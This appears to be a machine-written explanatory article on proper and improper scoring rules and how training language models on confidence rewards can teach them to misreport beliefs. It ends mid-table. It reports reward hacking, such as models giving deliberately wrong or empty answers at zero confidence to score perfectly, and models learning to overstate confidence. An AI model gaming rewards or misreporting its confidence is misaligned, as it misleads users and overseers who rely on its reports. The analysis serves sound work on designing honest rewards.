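# Improper rewards for stated uncertainty and how they train agents to misreport beliefs

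## What it means for a reward to be honest about uncertainty

An agent asked a question can state how sure it is by giving a probability, giving an interval around a number, or declining to answer. Whoever trains or tests the agent can reward that statement using a scoring rule, a formula that sets the size of the reward once the true answer is known. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, economists later used them to learn people's opinions, and developers of language models now use them as training signals. Some scoring rules give the highest reward when the agent states what its information supports. Improper scoring rules can give a higher reward for a different statement, and an agent that learns from reward tends to move towards that statement.

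This problem was known at the US Weather Bureau long before anyone trained a language model. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to predict the weather. Brier proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be graded by squared error, a measure now called the Brier score.

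### Belief, report and outcome

Suppose a language model has answered a history question, and everything it has to go on supports a 70% chance that the answer is right. That 0.7 is its belief. The model then states a confidence number, c, which is its report. The report may be 0.7, but nothing forces it to be. Finally a grader compares the answer with the key and marks it right or wrong, and that is the outcome. The grader sees the report and the outcome and never the belief, so the reward can depend only on those two. A reward scheme for stated confidence therefore comes down to a pair of functions: f(c), paid if the answer is right, and g(c), paid if it is wrong. An agent with belief q that states c can expect to earn

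q × f(c) + (1 − q) × g(c).

The agent's best report is the one that maximizes this sum. Whether that report is also honest depends on f and g.

A predictor can be 70% confident in an answer that is already on the page and is either right or wrong, because its information or computation is limited. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, noting that the objective probability in such cases is 0 or 1. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, warn against calling a forecaster's belief "the true probability", since two forecasters with different information will have different beliefs about the same question.

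A language model's "belief" is used here as a working term for the probability that its training, its prompt and any documents it has fetched support. The term makes no claim about inner experience. It has some empirical support, since language models have internal states that correlate with uncertainty, a finding that *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits to Kadavath and colleagues.

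### Proper and improper rewards

A reward is proper if, for every possible belief, reporting that belief honestly earns at least as much in expectation as any other report. It is strictly proper if the honest report always earns more in expectation than any other. It is improper if, for some beliefs, a dishonest report earns more in expectation than the honest one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extends the same definition from single probabilities to whole distributions. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster whose best judgement is the distribution Q has no incentive to report any other distribution.

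Three rules show the difference. The linear score charges the agent the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score charges the square of that distance. The log score pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened: ln(c) if the answer is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. With every score written as a reward, so that higher is better, an agent whose belief is 0.7 can expect the following:

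| Stated confidence | Negative linear score | Negative Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.63 |
| 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.38 | −0.22 | −0.64 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The Brier column's entry for a report of 0.9 comes from averaging two cases. The answer is right with probability 0.7, which gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.01, and wrong with probability 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.9² = 0.81. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, the expected loss for a report c is 0.21 + (c − 0.7)². The 0.21 comes from the agent's uncertainty about the answer and is the same for every report. Misreporting adds the squared term, which is zero only when c = 0.7. The same algebra works for any belief, so the negative Brier score is strictly proper.

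The log score is strictly proper too, and its column also peaks at 0.7, but it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier loss on a single answer can never exceed 1, while the log score has no lower bound. A report of 0.99 brings the expected reward down to −1.39, and an agent that claims certainty and is wrong incurs an infinite loss.

The linear score is improper, though it looks as reasonable as the other two. The values in its column keep rising until the report reaches 1.0, so an agent that is 70% sure does best to claim certainty. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

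A scheme that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the agent states, is proper because no report earns more than the honest one. It is not strictly proper, because stating 0.7 earns the same reward as stating 0.99 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. A short algebraic check on f and g shows whether a given pair is strictly proper, only proper, or improper.

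The Brier score is strictly a loss, where lower is better, so its negative is the reward. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that both conventions are used and that most recent work treats scores as losses. Brier's original formula also summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version above.

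An agent overclaims when it reports more certainty than its belief supports, as when the model with belief 0.7 states 0.9. It hedges when it reports less, say 0.55. Below one half, a lower probability means more certainty, so stating 0 on a belief of 0.2 is also overclaiming.

Forecasters have long used "hedging" more loosely, for any report that departs from belief, which can be confusing. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) examines the influenza forecasting competitions of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which gave credit for probability placed on weeks next to the correct one. A forecaster who thought the season was equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5 did best to name week 4 with certainty. Bracher calls this hedging, although in the narrower sense it is overclaiming.

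### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Properness is a property of a reward, while calibration is how closely the stated probabilities in an agent's track record match observed frequencies. An agent that states 0.7 on a thousand answers is calibrated at 0.7 if about seven hundred of them turn out right.

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose an agent states 0.9 on a hundred answers and gets 70 right, then states 0.6 on another hundred and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

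An agent can have a low ECE without being able to tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. For example, two agents might each get 70% of their answers right. The first states 0.7 every time. The second can tell easy questions from hard ones, so it states 0.95 on half of them and 0.45 on the rest, and is right at those rates. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first agent and about 0.15 for the second.

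In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who stated 30% every time would match the frequency of rain exactly but show no skill at telling one day from another. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The forecasts in his example, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

Calibrated forecasts can still lack sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 rounds in which one forecaster knew the current state of the atmosphere and another always issued the long-run average distribution. Both forecasters passed a standard calibration check. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* therefore recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Proper scores reward both qualities.

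### How training acts on a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward ones less probable. For language models, the update usually works on the log-probability of the sampled text. Over many rounds, probability concentrates on a narrow set of high-reward outputs, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) describes. A stated confidence is part of the text, so if the reward depends on it, training also shifts it toward values that earn high reward.

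Much current training of language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). A program checks the answer, in place of a learned model of human preferences, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for updating the model. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean, then makes responses above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. Using the group's mean removes the need for a second network to estimate how good a typical response would be. The original version also divides each reward's difference from the mean by the spread of rewards in the group, which can distort an otherwise proper reward.

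Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, and each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group mean. Four samples give the same answer to a question and state confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the answer is right, training makes reports of 0.8 and 0.9 more likely. If it is wrong, training makes 0.6 and 0.7 more likely and 0.9 much less likely. Over many such questions, of which the model gets 70% right, the average advantage is +0.015 for a report of 0.7, +0.005 for 0.6 and 0.8, and −0.025 for 0.9, so training settles towards 0.7. With the linear score, the average advantages are instead −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06, in ascending order of confidence. A wrong answer still favors the lowest report, but right answers are more common, so the highest report gains most on average and the model learns to overstate its confidence.

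A model can learn to misreport its beliefs in this way without intending to deceive. It need not represent its belief, compare it with the report and decide to misstate it, because the updates reinforce whichever way of reporting earned more reward. The same can happen to people who tune forecasting software. Bracher strongly doubts that the influenza teams consciously gamed their improper score, but points out that routine methods for optimizing a forecast against a metric could have had the same effect without the teams noticing. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, make the point more generally for weather models, whose scores can improve through better information or through a shift towards whatever the score rewards.

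Plain reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is different because its reward ignores stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and asked for a confidence number only at test time. The model got 63% of answers right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as if it had stated complete certainty every time. Adding a Brier term to the reward reduced ECE to 0.03 at nearly the same accuracy.

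### Three faults that look alike

Suppose an auditor collects all the answers that a model gave with a stated confidence of 0.9 and finds that only 70% are right. The model may be exaggerating its confidence, but a wrong belief or a noisy report would produce the same result.

With a wrong belief, the model's information supports 0.9, perhaps because its training text repeats a popular mistake, and the model reports that belief accurately. Better information would fix this. With a noisy report, the belief is 0.7 but the stated number varies between attempts, sometimes 0.5 and sometimes 0.9. Because the auditor has selected the attempts where the number was high, the noise looks like overconfidence, even if the reports average exactly 0.7. Averaging over repeated attempts helps. When Damani and colleagues had their Brier-trained model assess the same answer several times, the stated confidence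 varied little for most questions, and averaging improved the Brier score only modestly. With a report distorted by reward, the belief is 0.7, but the model has been trained to state 0.9 because 0.9 earned a higher reward. The reward has to change in this case, because neither more information nor averaging would correct the report.

Brier's paper tabulates a series of 85 rain forecasts made by people. Rain followed only about half of the forecasts that gave it a probability of 80% or more. We cannot tell from the table whether the forecasters misjudged the weather or stated higher probabilities than they believed.

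*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to search the news and forecast events, formalizes part of this distinction. It separates the forecast that all the evidence available on a given date would support, the forecast that the evidence the agent gathered would support, and the forecast the agent reports. The information gap is the difference between the first two, and the reporting gap is the difference between the last two. This division is useful, but the reporting gap combines noise, bad reasoning about good evidence, and reports that misstate what the agent believes. An improper reward accounts only for the misstatement, and isolating that takes more than a list of reports and outcomes.

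## How to test a confidence reward

A designer can check a confidence reward on paper before any training run. With p standing for the agent's belief that its answer is right, the check has four steps:

1. Write down f(c) and g(c), the rewards for a right and a wrong answer stated with confidence c.
2. Form the expected reward, p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c).
3. Find the value of c that makes the expected reward largest.
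4. Check that this value is c = p, and repeat for every p from 0 to 1.

A reward is improper if, for even one belief, reporting something else earns more on average than reporting that belief, so the test has to cover the whole range of beliefs. The linear score, for example, passes at 0, 0.5 and 1 and fails everywhere else.

### A shortcut for smooth rewards

When f and g are smooth, calculus replaces the search. The expected reward has zero slope at its peak:

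p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c) = 0.

Under a proper reward this must hold at c = p, whatever p is, so it must still hold after c takes the place of p. Dividing by c(1 − c) then gives

f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this condition in a theorem about reward functions that also reward correctness.

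Let w(c) be the common value of the two sides. The slope of the expected reward is then w(c) × (p − c). If w is positive, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls, so only the honest report maximizes it. For the negative Brier score, w is 2 at every confidence level. For the log score, it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has w = 0, so it leaves the agent indifferent to which confidence it reports.

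The test should also check the sign of w. A programmer who forgets the minus sign and uses the Brier loss as the reward gets w = −2. The two sides of the equation still match, but the honest report now has the lowest expected reward, and an agent with a belief of 0.9 maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.

The size of w determines how much expected reward an agent loses by misreporting. This loss, which Tan and colleagues call the miscalibration penalty, is the expected reward for the honest report minus the expected reward for the report the agent made. Under the Brier score it is (c − p)², so overstating and understating a belief by the same amount lose the same reward. Under the log score, an agent with a belief of 0.7 loses 0.15 by stating 0.9 but only 0.08 by stating 0.5.

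A designer can also work backwards, choosing any positive w and integrating to get f and g. If the reward for a right answer is exactly c, then f′ = 1 and w = 1/(1 − c), so the reward for a wrong answer must be c + ln(1 − c), plus any constant. Tan and colleagues test this pair among other schemes. With the constant set to zero, a wrong answer stated at 0.9 confidence earns −1.40, well below the −0.9 it would earn under a symmetric penalty of −c.

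If the reward function has jumps, or the agent must choose from a fixed set of confidence values, a short program can carry out the four steps without derivatives. It computes the expected reward of every allowed report at beliefs of 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The program should ideally run on the reward code that the training job will use, including all clipping and bonuses.

An agent that must choose from a fixed menu of confidence values often cannot state its exact belief, so the requirement has to be slightly looser. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapt the Brier score to models that state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and prove that the best report is then the number nearest the belief, such as 67 for a belief of 0.667. Tan and colleagues show, under mild assumptions, that for other strictly proper rewards the best report is the nearest allowed value above or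 below the belief. It need not be the closer of the two. If the menu runs in tenths, an agent with a belief of 0.96 should state 1.0 under the Brier score but 0.9 under the log score, because the log score's penalty for a wrong answer at 1.0 is infinite.

### Linear and absolute-error rewards

A reward of +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one is improper, even though the agent can lose exactly as much as it can win. Its expected value is pc − (1 − p)c, or (2p − 1)c. This is a straight line in c, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. The shortcut also shows that the reward is improper, because f′(c)/(1 − c) is 1/(1 − c) and −g′(c)/c is 1/c, and these are equal only at c = 0.5.

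The linear score introduced earlier, also called absolute error, has f(c) = −(1 − c) and g(c) = −c. Its expected reward is (2p − 1)c − p. The extra −p does not depend on the report, so it does not change which report is best. Adding a constant to f or g cannot change the best report either, though it can change whether the agent gains by answering correctly.

The symmetric linear rule in *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a reward of this family. It is improper, although the paper describes it as strictly proper. The rule gives c − 1/k for a right answer and −(c − 1/k) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and k is the number of answer options, so a guess stated as a guess scores zero. For an agent with belief p, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(c − 1/k), which is again a straight line in c. With four options and an allowed range of 0.25 to 0.99, an agent with a belief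 of 0.6 expects 0.07 from stating 0.6 and 0.148 from stating 0.99.

The mistake had little effect on the paper's results. Fang and colleagues use a log rule, which passes the test, for their main experiments and use the linear rule only for a comparison on two models and two question sets. In that comparison, the log rule did better on average by 0.011 in expected calibration error (ECE) and 0.007 in Brier score, but these differences are within the variation between runs.

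The likely reason is that nothing in the method maximizes the score. REHEARSE involves no training. The model plays 50 rounds of a quiz about popular misconceptions, and a program then pastes the record of the game into the prompt before each test question. The record includes the score for every round, but also the model's running accuracy, its average confidence and a verdict on whether it is overconfident. The program reaches that verdict by comparing average confidence with accuracy, whichever scoring rule is in use. A model told that it is overconfident can therefore lower its confidence without working out which report would have scored highest.

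The game record also had a modest effect, reducing average ECE across four models from 0.311 to 0.279. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 0.166, and combining the two reduced it to 0.130. Fang and colleagues conclude that other teams can use whichever of the two rules is more convenient. That may be harmless for prompting, but a team that used the linear rule as a training reward would push its model to report 99% confidence whenever its estimated chance of being right was above 50%, and 25% otherwise.

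### Scoring confidence against an average

Absolute error becomes much less harmful when the target is an average over many answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) sample eight responses to each question, as GRPO does anyway, and penalize a stated confidence by its absolute distance from a target. The target gives equal weight to the share of the eight responses that are right and to whether this particular response is right. Tan and colleagues correctly object that the reward is not proper, but the size of the distortion depends on how the target weights those two parts.

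Expected absolute error is lowest when the model reports the median of the target, while expected squared error is lowest when it reports the mean. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so its median is also 0 or 1. The accuracy of a group of eight attempts at a question usually falls between 0 and 1. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right and the model cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones. If the target is group accuracy alone, the best reports under absolute error for beliefs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.875. Larger groups bring the best reports even closer to the beliefs.

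With the half-and-half target, the best reports are 0.19, 0.75 and 0.94. Larger groups do not fix this, because half of the target is still a single outcome. As the group grows, the agent's best report approaches the midpoint between its belief and the nearer extreme, for example 0.8 for a belief of 0.6. Ma and colleagues' proof that their approach leads to honest confidence assumes a strictly proper score, which absolute error is not. Squaring the difference would fix the reward under the same assumptions, because the mean of the target is p for any mix and any group size.

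The experiments do not follow the algebra neatly. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Weight on group accuracy | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Training on group accuracy alone gave the worst calibration, mostly on hard problems, even though that target distorts the best reports least. On MATH-500, the model trained this way had an ECE of 0.038, slightly better than the half-and-half version. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, a difficult school competition, its ECE was 0.433, compared with 0.130 for the half-and-half version. The paper's explanation is that training on single outcomes teaches a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which training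 on a group average cannot do.

The low ECE of 0.138 from single outcomes alone is more surprising, because the best report there is always 0 or 1. If the model can usually tell whether it has solved a problem, its beliefs are already close to 0 or 1, and rounding them adds little calibration error. Training also lasted only about 120 steps and may have ended before the reports reached 0 or 1.

An auditor also cannot identify an improper reward from the spread of the reported confidence values. Ma and colleagues describe their model's values as balanced and continuous, but *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that values from their method cluster on a few numbers, and that right and wrong answers share those numbers. It reports the same clustering in models trained with Damani and colleagues' Brier-based reward, which is strictly proper.

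### Bonuses and weights

Many improper rewards are proper rewards with an added incentive. Suppose a team trains with the negative Brier score and wants more decisive answers, so it adds a bonus of 0.1 for every right answer stated with a confidence of 0.8 or more. If an agent with a belief of 0.6 reports 0.8, it lowers its expected Brier reward by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 but gains an expected bonus of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so exaggerating increases its expected reward. An agent with a belief of 0.3 would lose 0.25 and gain only 0.03, so it does better by reporting 0.3.

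The best report is 0.8 for any belief between about 0.56 and 0.8, and the belief itself otherwise. The derivative condition misses this incentive to misreport because the reward has the same slope as the Brier score on both sides of the cut-off. A search over a grid of reports finds it.

Weighting is a subtler change. A team worried about confident errors might double the Brier loss on wrong answers and leave it alone on right ones. In general, suppose that a proper score S is multiplied by w₁ when the event happens and by w₀ when it does not. The expected reward is

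p w₁ S(c, 1) + (1 − p) w₀ S(c, 0).

Dividing by w₁p + w₀(1 − p) does not change which report is best, and it turns the expression into the ordinary expected score of an agent with a different belief. Since S is proper, that different belief is the best report:

c = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

The odds an agent does best to state are its believed odds multiplied by w₁/w₀. Doubling the loss on wrong answers therefore halves the stated odds, so an agent with a belief of 0.6 does best to state 0.43. Doubling the loss on right answers instead would make it 0.75. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) derives the odds form for people who have a stake in what they are forecasting. For example, a voter may care more about winning a prize if their preferred candidate also wins, which has the same effect as a larger w₁.

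Weights can enter the reward without anyone choosing them. If a data filter discards half of the wrong answers and keeps all the right ones, the agent trains as though w₀ were one half. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can also create weights. When the weights are known and constant, the user can undo the distortion by multiplying the reported odds by w₀/w₁. A team that wants to punish confident errors more harshly can switch to a proper score that does so, such as the log score.

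The best reports under each scheme are as follows, with a belief below one half meaning that the answer is probably wrong.

| Reward | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Direction of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score or log score | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | None |
| Brier loss with the minus sign forgotten | 1 | 0 | 0 | To the opposite extreme |
| +c if right, −c if wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | To the nearer extreme (overclaiming) |
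| Absolute error, single outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | To the nearer extreme (overclaiming) |
| Linear rule of Fang and colleagues, four options | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 | To the upper limit for beliefs above one half, to the lower limit for beliefs below it |
| Absolute error, accuracy of eight responses | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.875 | Small, in either direction |
| Absolute error, half-and-half target of Ma and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.94 | Part of the way to the nearer extreme (overclaiming) |
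| Negative Brier score, plus 0.1 if right at 0.8 or above | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Up to the cut-off, for beliefs just below it |
| Negative Brier score, doubled when right | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Upward |
| Negative Brier score, doubled when wrong | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.82 | Downward |

### What people do when money depends on it

We can use algebra to find the report that earns most, but an agent still has to discover it. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) tested whether people do. They selected subjects with linear utility, meaning that each extra dollar within the range of the rewards was worth about the same to them, and asked them for probability forecasts. Under an improper rule, inexperienced subjects often missed the best strategy at first, but over many periods they came to exploit it by misreporting their beliefs.

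Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, compared three scoring rules. They paid 48 Princeton students for forecasts, a third of them by a linear rule, a third by a quadratic rule (a form of the Brier score) and a third by a log rule. The students first played a two-player game in which each player picks red or green. They then watched records of seven pairs who had played it in an earlier experiment, and forecast one player's next choice 35 times. Because a log score can be infinitely bad, all forecasts had to lie between 10% and 90%.

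| | Linear | Quadratic | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of forecasts from 50%, in points | 19.4 | 16.4 | 10.2 |
| Share of forecasts at the 10% or 90% limit | 33.2% | 19.6% | 2.5% |
| Slope of actual choices on forecasts (1 is perfect) | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, as expected from the algebra, and they had almost no predictive value. When students paid by that rule gave green a 90% chance, the player chose green 37% of the time. Yet two-thirds of the linear forecasts were not at a limit, where a student maximizing expected money would have put nearly all of them. Results also differed between the two proper rules, although honest reporting is the best strategy under both. The log rule's heavier penalty for confident errors may have made students cautious. A proper rule did not make the students good forecasters, since a slope of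 0.3 is far below 1.

Nobody in that experiment knew what the students believed. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by telling participants the probability. For example, an experimenter would say that the computer had an eight-in-ten chance of selecting a red urn, then ask how likely red was. The binarized scoring rule determined participants' pay by turning a Brier-type score into a chance of winning $8. A person who reports q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. Since the report affects only the chance of winning a fixed prize, even people who dislike risk do best by reporting honestly.

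About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All heard that an accurate report would give the best chance of winning, but they saw different amounts of detail about the payoffs. The table shows the share of reports that differed from the stated probability.

| What participants saw | All probabilities | Probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff numbers | 41.5% | 52.8% |
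| Full payoff numbers and a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No payoff numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Showing people the incentives made them less honest. When participants saw the full numbers, their false reports tended towards 50% and were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In another version, participants learned about the payoffs only from feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

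The payoffs help explain why. With a true probability of 0.8, an honest report gives an 84% overall chance of winning. Reporting 0.7 lowers that to 83% but raises the chance of winning if the urn turns out blue from 36% to 51%. Many people seem to accept that trade as a kind of insurance. Danz and colleagues also had participants choose among the pairs of lotteries without asking about their beliefs, and a large majority did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

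A model trained on the Brier score has the same problem, because expected reward changes little near the honest report. Misreporting by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01. The model has no payoff table to misread, but the training signal that would correct the last 0.1 of error is weak, and noise can easily hide it.

The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more confident than women about how they ranked. The gap reappeared only when participants did not see the payoff numbers. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

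## Rewards that score an answer and its confidence together

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't control whether it rains, the model can influence the outcome through its choice of answer. It can therefore make a perfect forecast by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

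The four-step test misses this problem because it takes the belief p as given and checks only which report is best. A reward can pass the test and still give the agent an incentive to lower p. Tan and colleagues call the result confidence reward hacking. The model deliberately answers wrongly or gives up, because doing so and stating low confidence earns more than an honest attempt.

### Why a confidence score is not enough by itself

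Under the negative Brier score, an agent that honestly reports its belief p that its answer is correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p). For a belief of 0.95, that is about −0.05. If the agent instead gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, it earns exactly 0, the highest possible reward. The log score has the same flaw. Under either score, an agent that tries to answer correctly can expect to match that reward only if it is certain to be right.

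As a comparison, Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained on HotpotQA with plain RLVR and continued training it on the negative Brier score alone. Accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, so it would have looked perfect to a team that measured only calibration.

Tan and colleagues saw the same collapse in a 3-billion-parameter model. Training on the Brier or log score alone left its accuracy below 0.1% on all four datasets, at every level of difficulty.

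This problem does not arise when a system forecasts fixed events. If the question is "Will the bill pass by June?" and the system states a probability, it cannot choose which event it is scored on, so the Brier score works as intended. The problem does arise if the question is "Who will win the election?" and the system states its confidence in whichever name it gives, because it can answer "unknown" with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score.

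### How large the reward for a right answer must be

The natural repair is to pay for right answers as well. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the Brier loss, multiplied by some weight k, is subtracted from every answer:

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc².

The extra 1 does not depend on c, so the honest report is still the best one. An agent that reports honestly can expect

p − k p(1 − p).

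The honest reward has to rise with p for the agent to gain from being right more often. Its slope is 1 − k + 2kp, which has its minimum, 1 − k, at p = 0, so the reward rises over the whole range of p only if k is at most 1. At k = 1 the reward is p². At k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so giving up earns a higher reward than trying on any question that the model would probably get wrong.

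If the reward is the log score plus 1 for a right answer, an agent that honestly reports its belief p has an expected reward of p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Giving up earns more than this for any belief below about 0.65.

| Honest expected reward | p = 0 (giving up) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score alone | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
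| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and log score | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

At k = 2, the honest reward falls until p = 0.25 and doesn't return to zero until p = 0.5. The higher threshold matters more because any language model can deliberately give a wrong answer. The same gap affects Tan and colleagues' recipe for setting the belief below which a model should abstain. Applied to the k = 1 reward with a target of 0.25, the recipe yields half of the k = 2 reward plus a constant, so giving up brings a higher reward than an honest attempt at any belief below 0.5.

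Very low confidence shows most clearly why some rewards fail. If an honest agent's chance of being right goes up slightly, its expected reward changes in proportion to f(p) − g(p), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn at that confidence. Under the correctness-and-log reward, an agent that honestly states 1% earns 1 + ln(0.01), or −3.6, if it is right and −0.01 if it is wrong, so it is much better off being wrong. Under the Brier version with k = 1, a right answer at 1% earns 0.02 and a wrong one earns −0.0001, so being right is still slightly better.

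This is why Damani and colleagues require a bounded score. At any confidence c, the Brier loss for a right answer exceeds the loss for a wrong one by 1 − 2c, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness always offsets it. For the log score, the excess is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness can offset it at every c.

Clipping the confidence limits the excess. The score then treats any confidence below some small ε as ε and any confidence above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. The limit may still be high. With ε = 0.001 it is 6.9, so the reward for a right answer must be at least 6.9 times the weight on the log score. If both weights stay at 1, clipping works only when it confines the confidence to between 27% and 73%, which makes the report nearly useless. Clipping lightly and reducing the weight on the log score works better. Tan and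 colleagues use a log weight of about 0.19 and a lowest possible confidence of 1/202, which is just enough to make a right answer worth more than a wrong one at every allowed confidence.

Their theorem covers rewards in which the payment for correctness itself varies with confidence. A smooth scheme gives no incentive to misreport or to answer wrongly if it meets three conditions:

1. The slopes satisfy f′(c)/(1 − c) = −g′(c)/c, as in the shortcut for testing properness.
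2. The common value of the two sides, w(c), is never negative.
3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If w is always positive, the incentives for honesty and effort are both strict. The first two conditions ensure that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the third needs checking only at the lowest allowed confidence. A designer can add this comparison of f and g to the paper test. The pair f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c) passes, since both are 0 at c = 0. Adding a constant of 0.1 to g would leave the best report unchanged but make the scheme hackable by raising g above f at 0. Tan and colleagues also prove that every scheme meeting the conditions is a blend of quizzes with different thresholds for abstaining, plus constants.

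In theory, hacking should be all or nothing on each question. Under a proper scheme, the expected reward for honest reporting is convex in p, so its maximum over any range is at one end. Answering carelessly some of the time therefore never earns more than the better of full effort and giving up completely.

### RLCR compared with a right-or-wrong reward

The k = 1 scheme is the reward in RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the method Damani and colleagues used for the Brier-trained model described earlier. They prove that this reward favors both honest confidence and the answer most likely to be right.

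Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model, and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the spread of rewards. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each HotpotQA question normally comes with two paragraphs containing the needed facts, but the researchers removed one from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with too little information. The table gives accuracy, then ECE.

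| Training data | Test data | Before training | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
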